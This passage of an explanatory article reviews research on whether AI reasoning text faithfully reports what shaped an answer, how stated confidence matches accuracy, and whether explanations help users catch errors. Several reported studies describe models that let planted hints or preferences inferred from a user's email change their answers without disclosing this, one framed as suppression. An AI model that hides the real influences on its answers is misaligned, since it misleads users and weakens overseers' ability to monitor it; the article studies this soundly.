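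Checking the arithmetic, however carefully, would not lead a reader to that answer, and the answer has no bearing on whether $64 is correct. A reader could get this question and most of the others wrong and still check every calculation accurately. The experiment did not ask readers to check the calculations. It shows that they cannot reconstruct, from the text alone, how one sentence affected the next. This finding applies only to the next sentence, since a model that writes a different one may still reach the same total.

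### What the text leaves out

In a different kind of experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features swayed models whose step-by-step explanations never mentioned them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a version with six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Texts that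 omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so readers could not take length or apparent thoroughness as a sign that the text had disclosed the hint.

Both models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. The rate also depended heavily on the hint.

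| Hint pointing to a wrong answer | Reasoning text acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data label attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The two hints at the top are closest to everyday use, where people often tell a chatbot what they, or someone they respect, already think.

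The higher overall rate should not be read as progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues had put at 39%, scored 74.8% in Young's version. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judging was more generous, and that the model itself may have changed. The rate also depends heavily on the counting method. For the figures in the table, Young used a language model to judge whether the text relied on the hint. A second method, which began with a search for words such as "professor", gave 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. So the text nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not show that the professor's opinion had determined the answer. A user who read it might well conclude that the model had considered the opinion and then reached its answer independently.

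Young also found such words in about 29% of the final answers, compared with about 88% of the reasoning texts. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0% and 93%. Young interprets this as suppression, meaning that the model recognises the hint but leaves it out of the answer. A more mundane explanation is that multiple-choice answers are short and leave little room for mentioning it. Either way, someone who sees only the answer usually finds no mention of the hint.

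### Preferences picked up from email and memory

Hints about exam questions are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines situations closer to those an assistant with access to a person's files might face. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and has information that suggests the user's politics. This information appears either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, such as one that fetches email. It is either a direct summary or raw material, such as a chain of messages, from which the model would have to infer the preference.

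Gema and colleagues set a stricter test than whether the text mentions the preference. They counted how often, when the answer matched the preference, the reasoning text stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. They call this the verbalised commitment rate. From it they calculate how often an answer goes along with a preference with no such statement:

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − verbalised commitment rate)

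If half of a model's answers match the user's preference, and the decision to match appears in the reasoning text for 60% of those, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers match the preference with no mention of it in the reasoning text.

In tests of 15 open-weight models, all of them stated their decision to adopt a preference less often in their reasoning text when the preference came through a tool than when the same wording appeared in the user's message. They adopted the preference without saying so 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came through the tool. They also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tool and user message in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because disclosure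 got worse for preferences in the user's own message.

Some of these answers may have matched the preference anyway, in which case there was no decision to report. The researchers kept only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the information, which reduced this problem but could not remove it. The difference between the two routes is still worrying, because users know what they typed but are much less likely to remember what is in an old email. The reasoning text is therefore least informative about the influences that users would find hardest to guess.

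A model's internal activity can sometimes reveal an influence on its answer before any reasoning text exists. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes probes, simple detectors that Mirtaheri and Belkin trained on this activity. Before the model had written a word, the probes could predict whether it would use a planted hint, and they did so about as well as a language model that read the whole reasoning text afterwards. This suggests that part of what determines an answer can be in place before the reasoning text begins, though it doesn't prove that the answer was already fixed.

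### Finding the cause by changing the question

Researchers need another way to find out what an answer depended on in ordinary conversations, which contain no planted hints. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system look for odd responses to real prompts, edit each prompt, and sample new answers to see which edits made the odd behavior disappear. They judge an explanation by whether it helps predict the results of such edits.

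In one case, misleading input names caused Google's Gemma-3-27B to make a mistake when explaining a small computer program. The program had a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma said that the inputs 10 and 2 would give a number from 2 to 9. The function actually multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down, and adds the second, so the result can be anything from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" but left the arithmetic unchanged, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

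A sensible explanation that traced the error through the arithmetic would have missed its cause. Gemma wrote no reasoning text in this case, because Karvonen and colleagues ran most of their tests with that feature off. When they applied the method to models that reason at length, they found many responses whose cause was hard to predict even after reading the reasoning text, and some in which the text was plainly unfaithful. These findings counter the objection that researchers create unfaithful reasoning by planting misleading hints. They don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers were looking for unexpected behaviour.

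### Which versions people find readable

People also don't enjoy reading raw reasoning text, which is a more basic problem with using it as an explanation. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed people five questions about which events overlapped in time, each with an answer and one of four kinds of text. Twenty-five people saw each kind. The raw text came from DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and post-hoc explanations of it. The fourth kind, verified traces, came from a program that picked out the relevant facts and set out correct steps.

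| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Raw R1 text | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Verified trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

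Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, though values such as 4.54 look more like averages. The raw text scored worst in every row. Verified traces scored best in most, although people reported putting more effort into them (2.86) than into summaries (2.39) or post-hoc explanations (2.17).

The researchers also trained four smaller models on the four kinds of text, and three of them became most accurate after training on the raw R1 text. This fits the whiteboard comparison, in which notes that are tiresome for others to read can still be very useful to the person solving the problem.

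People gave the verified traces 4.86 out of 5 when asked whether the text helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. This rating is especially doubtful because a program had assembled those traces from the facts in the passage, so they could not show how a language model reached its conclusion. People seem to have rated how well the text supported the answer, which is reasonable to value, although the question asked how the model arrived at it. The study's measure of "faithfulness" is similarly ambiguous because it asked about gaps and agreement with the given facts, and readers had no way to compare the text with the model's computation.

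Palod and colleagues got a different result with difficult science and mathematics problems. Their participants rated raw reasoning text and summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. Readers may appreciate a summary when the question is about overlapping dates but struggle to use one when they can't follow the physics.

### What a summary adds and removes

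Bhambri and colleagues asked for summaries of under 100 words that highlighted "key events and outcomes". A summary that follows such instructions leaves out repetition, abandoned attempts and expressions of doubt. Much of this is clutter, but some of it is useful, since a reader who saw the model change its answer three times might want to check the last one.

A summary also adds another model's reading of the text. The summariser has to decide which steps mattered, and the graduates in the deletion experiment showed that such decisions can be unreliable when based on what the words appear to mean. Whether language models judge this better than people is an open question. In the glasses problem, a sensible summary would mention the discount and the eight pairs but leave out "Okay, let's see", which few users would want included.

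A summary also cannot restore what the reasoning text left out, such as the professor's influence on the answer. Even if the text mentions the professor's opinion, the summariser may drop it as a side issue. Omissions can therefore build up from one stage to the next while the result becomes easier to read.

Summarising reasoning text may soon require more interpretation. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret, with more jargon. As the original text becomes more specialised, non-specialists depend more on the summariser's choices.

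### An account of origin or an argument to check

People can treat reasoning text as an account of where the answer came from or as an argument that the answer is right. A valid mathematical proof shows that an answer is right no matter how its author found the answer. If the author had copied the answer from a stolen key, the proof would still be valid, but it would be false as an account of where the answer came from.

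Reasoning text is an unreliable account of how an answer was produced. It often leaves out influences that demonstrably changed the answer, and readers can't tell from it how one step affected another. It is still useful when it does disclose an influence, as it did more often than not with the hint in Young's experiment. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that even incomplete reasoning text can help people monitor AI systems. But users can be misled if they treat an omission as evidence. For example, if the text doesn't mention a user's politics, that is a poor reason to think they played no part in the answer.

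Reasoning text can be very useful as an argument to someone able to check it. To test this, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, took correct GPT-5 solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge and planted a single error in some of them, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Their 50 participants had to say whether a solution contained an error and where. Participants did this better with ordinary step-by-step text than with the more elaborate layouts they said they preferred. The task did not require the text to be a true record of the model's computation, and the researchers did not assume that it was.

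A careful reader may find errors of this kind because they appear in the text. Readers can't check other claims just by reading, such as "ruled out a refrigerant leak" in the refrigerator example, because no step in the text establishes them. Reasoning text can also make people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not they have checked anything.

The two uses are easiest to separate in mathematics, where a complete argument settles the question, and harder to separate in matters of judgement. Suppose a model has inferred a user's politics from their email and writes four reasons to vote against a resettlement plan. A reader who checked each reason might find them all true and relevant, but would miss the reasons the model would have given to somebody else. Asking for the strongest case on the other side, or repeating the question without access to the email, would be a better way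 to find those than reading the reasoning text more closely.

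## What people take confidence figures and words such as "likely" to mean

Most people who ask a chatbot about a refrigerator or a medicine can't check the reasoning behind its answer, so they judge it partly by how sure the chatbot seems. Confidence passes through three stages: a probability inside the model, the number or word the model writes, and the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

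Suppose the chatbot's internal probability for the faulty start relay is 60%, and answers it holds with that probability turn out right 50% of the time. It writes "80% likely". The owner assumes that it has checked the manual and feels 95% sure. Three errors add up to the owner's overconfidence:

reader − accuracy = (reader − stated) + (stated − internal) + (internal − accuracy)

95 − 50 = (95 − 80) + (80 − 60) + (60 − 50) = 15 + 20 + 10

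The errors can also cancel. An owner who halves every figure a machine gives would turn the chatbot's 80% into 40%, which is closer to the truth. None of the experiments below measured all three terms for the same answers, but together they cover them.

### The probability inside the model

A language model chooses each piece of text by giving every candidate a probability. When a question has four options, researchers can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 100%. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They also gave GPT-4o mini short trivia questions, then asked it whether each of its answers was true or false and took the probability of "true" as its confidence.

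They scored confidence in two ways. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. The other score, AUC, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were assigned at random.

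The three models' internal probabilities were off by 10 to 15 percentage points on average, with an AUC of 75% to 78%. Though far from perfect, these probabilities would help a user decide which answers to look up, but chatbots don't normally display them.

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence give different results. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small Qwen models each question ten times to see how far the answers agreed, and trained probes on the models' internal activity. Agreement between answers separated right from wrong better than the probes did, and about twice as well as the models' stated confidence, by a measure called resolution. Yet stated confidence had the lower calibration error. After rescaling, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, like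 a forecaster who predicts the average rainfall every day.

A model does not always contain an accurate confidence figure that could be extracted. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B's internal activity just before it answered. That activity distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 59%, about the same as the model's answer probabilities (62%).

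### The figure the model states

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how likely their answers were to be right. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Stated confidence changed less than accuracy did as questions got harder, so nearly all the models were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on difficult logic puzzles.

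To control the difficulty, the researchers gave models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also stated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the researchers took the true chance from American life tables. For guesses to be within one year, the models stated a chance of 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%.

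Models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated on this test. Across all the margins, they averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the other models averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. But a model can estimate the odds of a given lifespan from what it has learned about mortality, and it may have no comparable way to estimate the chance that it has misremembered a date.

A model's stated confidence may also be a better guide to whether it will stick with an answer than to whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then later showed them each answer again and had them choose between giving it to an imaginary user and saying "I don't know". In four models that did not reason at length, the ratings usually predicted this choice better than they predicted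 correctness. The median difference in AUC was 20 percentage points for numerical ratings and about 2 for probabilities read from inside the model. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their stated confidence.

Confidence ratings could predict which answers a model withholds very well even if they are just poor estimates of accuracy, because the model may withhold every answer it rates below some cut-off. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the model's internal probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model withheld an answer, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. The test assumes that the internal probabilities capture most of the evidence about the answer, which is reasonable but hard to prove. If Kumaran is right, a rating of "90%" reflects the model's willingness to stand by its answer more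 than the share of such answers that are right.

A stated figure also depends on how someone asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked the Qwen models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above two-thirds. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed on 26.8% of those questions. Numbers and labels barely correlated (0.13), and numbers and decisions did not agree (−0.07). These models are far smaller than the ones behind the main chatbots, so the size of the inconsistency may not carry over.

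*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives an example of a reasoning model that stated a confidence of 90 for a wrong answer. A probe of the same model's internal state was well calibrated on average over four sets of factual questions. The paper also describes training a model to state the probe's figure instead.

Social setting also affects how much models hedge. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and asked them to play roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. The models often expressed no uncertainty in a neutral setting but almost always did when addressing a monarch, often with both words and numbers. Because the questions were identical, the extra hedging probably reflected politeness more than doubt.

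### What readers infer from an ordinary explanation

Steyvers and colleagues showed people a question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked them for the probability that the answer was right. The readers did not see the model's internal probability. In an illustrative case, the model gave its wrong answer a 46% chance of being right, but a reader who saw the explanation put it at 95%.

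In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers shown with the model's normal explanation. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment with different wording.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, normal explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
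| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% | 69% |

Readers of normal explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may have exaggerated this. The researchers picked questions so that the model's confidence was spread evenly from low to high, so more of the answers than usual were doubtful. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of these questions, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. A reader who expected the usual 85% would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends on how readers ranked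 the answers rather than on how high their estimates were.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. The wording expressed confidence as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. Some answers had a long explanation, some a short one, and some only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

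Readers responded strongly to the wording, as one would hope, but they were also more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. The data were 25 times as probable under the hypothesis that long explanations raise confidence more than short ones as under the hypothesis that length makes no difference. Longer explanations did not make readers better at spotting wrong answers. Their AUC, which measures how well their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones (50% is chance), was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

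### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording reflected the model's internal probability. They reanalysed the second experiment rather than running a new one, keeping only the responses whose wording matched that probability. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" matched those between 65% and 75%, and "sure" matched anything higher.

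With the matched wording, readers' calibration error fell for all three models and their AUC rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. So readers could use information about confidence when the text contained it, but the ordinary explanations had left it out.

The figures in the table somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was 20.3 points and their AUC was 65%. Both are still better than with normal explanations, but the improvement is only a little over half as large as the table shows.

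Getting better at judging the model's answers did not help readers answer more accurately themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, readers also had to choose an option, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer about physics is doubtful doesn't teach readers the physics they need to correct it. Such a warning would be most useful outside the experiment, where they could look up the answer or ask somebody.

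Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why models write confident explanations even when their confidence in an answer is low. People who rate responses during training may prefer detailed, assured ones, so the model learns to produce them. Or, once the model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### What "85%" means to different people

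Adding a number might seem to avoid the problem of wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight regular AI users designs for a chatbot that answered questions about a medicine's side effects. Some versions put a confidence of 85% or 30% under the answer. Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high". But they disagreed about what the percentage measured:

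- the chance that the answer was right
- the share of the answer that was right
- how much of the answer came from, or matched, the source it cited
- a sign that the system had already checked its answer

These readings call for different behaviour. Suppose the answer makes 20 separate statements about side effects. If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, there is probably no error to find. If it is the share of statements that are right, three are wrong, and the patient should try to find them. If it measures agreement with a source, the answer's reliability depends on the source. A person who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answer has no reason to check it again. One participant said, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

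Several people switched between readings during an interview, apparently without noticing. All eight were under 30, and the interviews can't show how common each reading is. They do show that a percentage can look exact even when it is unclear what it is a percentage of. The exactness may also be misleading. Ulmer and colleagues note that people usually hear multiples of five as approximations when other people say them, but may take a figure from a machine as the result of a calculation. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, the models without extended reasoning gave rounded figures 91% of the time when estimating lifespans.

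Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, 77% about legal matters and 59% about everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources. Nearly 95% said they checked answers at least sometimes but not always, and about the same share felt at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy. The near-chance scores in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues give reason to doubt that this confidence is justified.

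### Confidence labels tested on 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high.

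Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

The table gives differences in standard deviations, a common measure of effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

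| Comparison | Rating | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| High against low confidence | Accuracy, before the reveal | about 0.17 |
| Right against wrong answer | Accuracy, before the reveal | 0.16 |
| Confidence label against percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.13 |
| Source icons against percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.16 |
| Gardening against medical question | Trust, before the reveal | 0.25 |
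| Right against wrong answer | Trust, after the reveal | 1.94 |

On the five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62, a difference of 0.15 points. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by the same amount. Medical answers got lower ratings for accuracy and trust whichever confidence indicator accompanied them. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions, but their tests found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level.

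The comparisons between types of indicator are hard to interpret because they combine high-confidence and low-confidence versions of the same design. An ideal indicator would raise trust in good answers and lower it in bad ones, so it could have the same average trust rating as a useless one. The percentage got the lowest trust ratings, but it was not necessarily the worst design. The experiment also could not show whether the indicators helped people spot errors, because high and low confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers, and relying on the label would not have helped participants tell them apart.

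After participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared, and correctness mattered most. This is to be expected, because a confidence figure is a substitute for knowing the answer, which participants now knew. The result suggests that a well-designed label won't protect a chatbot's reputation from its mistakes.

High confidence may slightly increase the loss of trust. Trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones, and this gap was somewhat larger when the answer was wrong. Part of the larger fall may only be the loss of trust that the label had added earlier. In the interviews, a participant who imagined a confident error said, "I would probably not use AI again."

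The participants had nothing at stake and saw only one answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would treat a chatbot whose figures they had learned to rely on or ignore.

### How people and models read probability words

Words pose a different problem because people assign them very different probabilities. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, speakers and listeners used "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%. Listeners also take a word to mean a higher chance when the event is common or serious. In one study, people thought "possible" deafness was more likely than "possible" insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Speakers also hedge for reasons other than doubt, such as politeness, and listeners may allow for that. A patient who reads "a serious reaction is possible" in a model's output may do the same, even though the model wasn't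 hedging to be polite.

Each person tends to use words such as "likely" fairly consistently, so friends and colleagues can learn what one another mean by "probably". Users can learn this about a chatbot only if it is consistent too.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for 11 expressions of probability, ten times each. They compared the results with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people. The models' numbers put the expressions in the same order as people's did, and were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and about 37 for people.

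Human answers for "possible" form two groups, one near zero and one near 50, so neither average describes a typical person very well. Presumably some people take the word to mean "it could happen" and others "it might well happen". Several of the more advanced models also became less consistent about this word when asked to explain their answer, though there were too few responses to tell whether the models were switching between the same two meanings.

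Apart from the three fixed points, models generally gave expressions higher numbers than people did. If "unlikely" and "likely" were exact opposites, their values would add up to 100. Their average values add up to 85 for people and about 96 for models. Petridis and colleagues point out that if a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance of side effects and a patient takes it to mean 18%, the patient is more reassured than the model's estimate justifies. If the same word describes the chance of recovery, the patient is too pessimistic.

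Another test measured how consistently each model matched words to numbers. Each model chose a word to fit a given number, and later converted that word back into a number. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time.

The human averages are decades old, and people may use some of these words differently now. The test also presented each expression alone, without an outcome such as deafness or insomnia, which would affect how a person reads it. Still, the overall agreement is close enough that different definitions can't explain most of the trouble users have with a model's "likely".

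### Knowing a word and using it accurately

Petridis and colleagues' example of the reassured patient is based on the assumption that "unlikely" in a model's answer means the same number the model gives when asked what the word means. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They had models answer questions using phrases such as "very likely", then looked for the score for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right. For comparison, they compiled human ratings of 115 phrases from earlier studies. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results on a set of science questions.

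| Phrase | Human rating | Score fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

A person would take "very likely" as a stronger recommendation than "I think". In GPT-4o's answers, it was a weaker one.

The fitting procedure pulls the scores of phrases with similar spelling towards each other and averages the scores when an answer contains several phrases, so the scores are not simple success rates. The zero for "likely" does not necessarily mean that every answer with that word was wrong. Several phrases also have exactly the same score, which suggests a rough fit. The order of the phrases is probably more informative than the numbers, but it too comes from one older model on one set of questions.

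Duan and colleagues found that the human ratings predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, with an AUC of 41%, where wrong answers had a slight tendency to come with more confident phrases than right ones.

GPT-4o was also one of the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested, and it did well, with an average error of 7 points when converting from number to word and back. So the same model can roughly match what people mean by these words and still use them in ways that mislead.

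The two studies tested different abilities. Saying what number "very likely" stands for requires knowledge of how people use the phrase, which a model can learn from the enormous amount of text it was trained on. Using the phrase accurately in an answer also requires a good estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. A new weather forecaster may know that "very likely" means about 85% and still say rain is very likely before many days that turn out dry. Finding this problem would require comparing the forecasts with the weather, because the forecaster would pass a vocabulary test.

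Another possible reason "very likely" did so badly is that a model may call most of its answers "certain" and use a weaker phrase only when something seems wrong. The weaker phrase would then be a warning, even though it sounds like an endorsement. This fits Kumaran's results, which suggest that models express confidence according to whether they would stand by an answer. Duan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a user who has read many of a model's answers might notice the pattern.

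An official scale could define "very likely" as, say, 80% to 90%. To check whether a model uses the phrase correctly, someone would still have to collect the answers where it wrote "very likely" and count how many were right.

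## When explanations persuade and when they help users spot errors

Users who can't tell how often a chatbot is right when it says "very likely" may rely on the accompanying explanation instead. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot wrong answers. Experiments on other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. A model's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points on questions from a law school admission test, but explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy on visual puzzles or on predictions about people's incomes and grades.

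An explanation helps people judge answers if they accept more of the right ones without accepting more of the wrong ones, or reject more of the wrong ones without also rejecting more of the right ones. Suppose an AI system is right with probability p, and people accept a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. Then:

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

false trust = (1 − p) × w / [p × r + (1 − p) × w]

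Accuracy here is the share of answers that people judge correctly, and false trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

An explanation that is merely persuasive makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. In an invented example, people accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a persuasive explanation raises these figures to 80% and 60%. If the AI is right half the time, people's accuracy in accepting or rejecting its answers is 60% both before and after. If the AI is right nine times in ten, their accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, although the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 20 percentage points. A company that tested the explanation with the more accurate AI might think it had helped people judge the answers, even though they would have scored 90% by accepting everything.

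### Hard science problems

Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions so that half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each participant judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Participants had finished high school, so they knew the subjects well enough to follow an explanation but usually not well enough to solve the question themselves. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

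One of five groups of 25 people saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the raw reasoning text, a summary of it, a post-hoc argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
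| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was highest with the answer alone, and all four kinds of explanation lowered it. These figures don't support their conclusions that reasoning text and one-sided arguments increased false trust, and that only two-sided arguments lowered it. Summaries, two-sided arguments and, only barely, reasoning text all led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided arguments with both effects.

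False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell with both kinds of explanation, but for different reasons. People who saw the answer alone accepted 110 answers, of which 52 were wrong. People who saw reasoning text accepted 129, of which 54 were wrong. They caught no more errors than the first group, but they accepted more right answers, so a smaller share were wrong. People who saw arguments for and against also accepted 110 answers, but only 45 were wrong. If this drop in the number of wrong answers accepted is real, it is the kind of improvement a designer would want.

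The sample is too small to say whether two-sided arguments improved accuracy. The counts give an accuracy of 53.1% with the answer alone (the table's 53.8% seems to be a slip), and accuracy was 7.3 points higher with two-sided arguments (95% interval −2.6 to +17.0). Palod and colleagues also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems, and there the gain was statistically significant (p = .032). But it was one of 15 comparisons, and they mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The regression's interval is also about a quarter narrower than the one from the raw counts, which is odd because allowing for differences between people usually widens it.

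The published example of a two-sided argument is another reason for caution. The AI had correctly evaluated an integral. The case against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, but did not identify any in this solution. A participant would have had to do the calculus to know whether the solution contained any of them.

People's sense that an explanation had helped them was a poor guide to whether it helped them spot errors. After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants who saw reasoning text accepted 43 of 51 wrong answers when they found the text helpful, but 11 of 49 when they found it unhelpful (counts calculated from the published percentages). Confusing text may have made people more cautious. Alternatively,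 because they rated the explanation after deciding, people who already doubted an answer may have given its explanation a lower rating.

### Checking an answer against solving the problem

A person may need a long time to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051, but can check that 83 × 97 works in less than a minute. An explanation that shows the multiplication lets them confirm an answer they might never have found.

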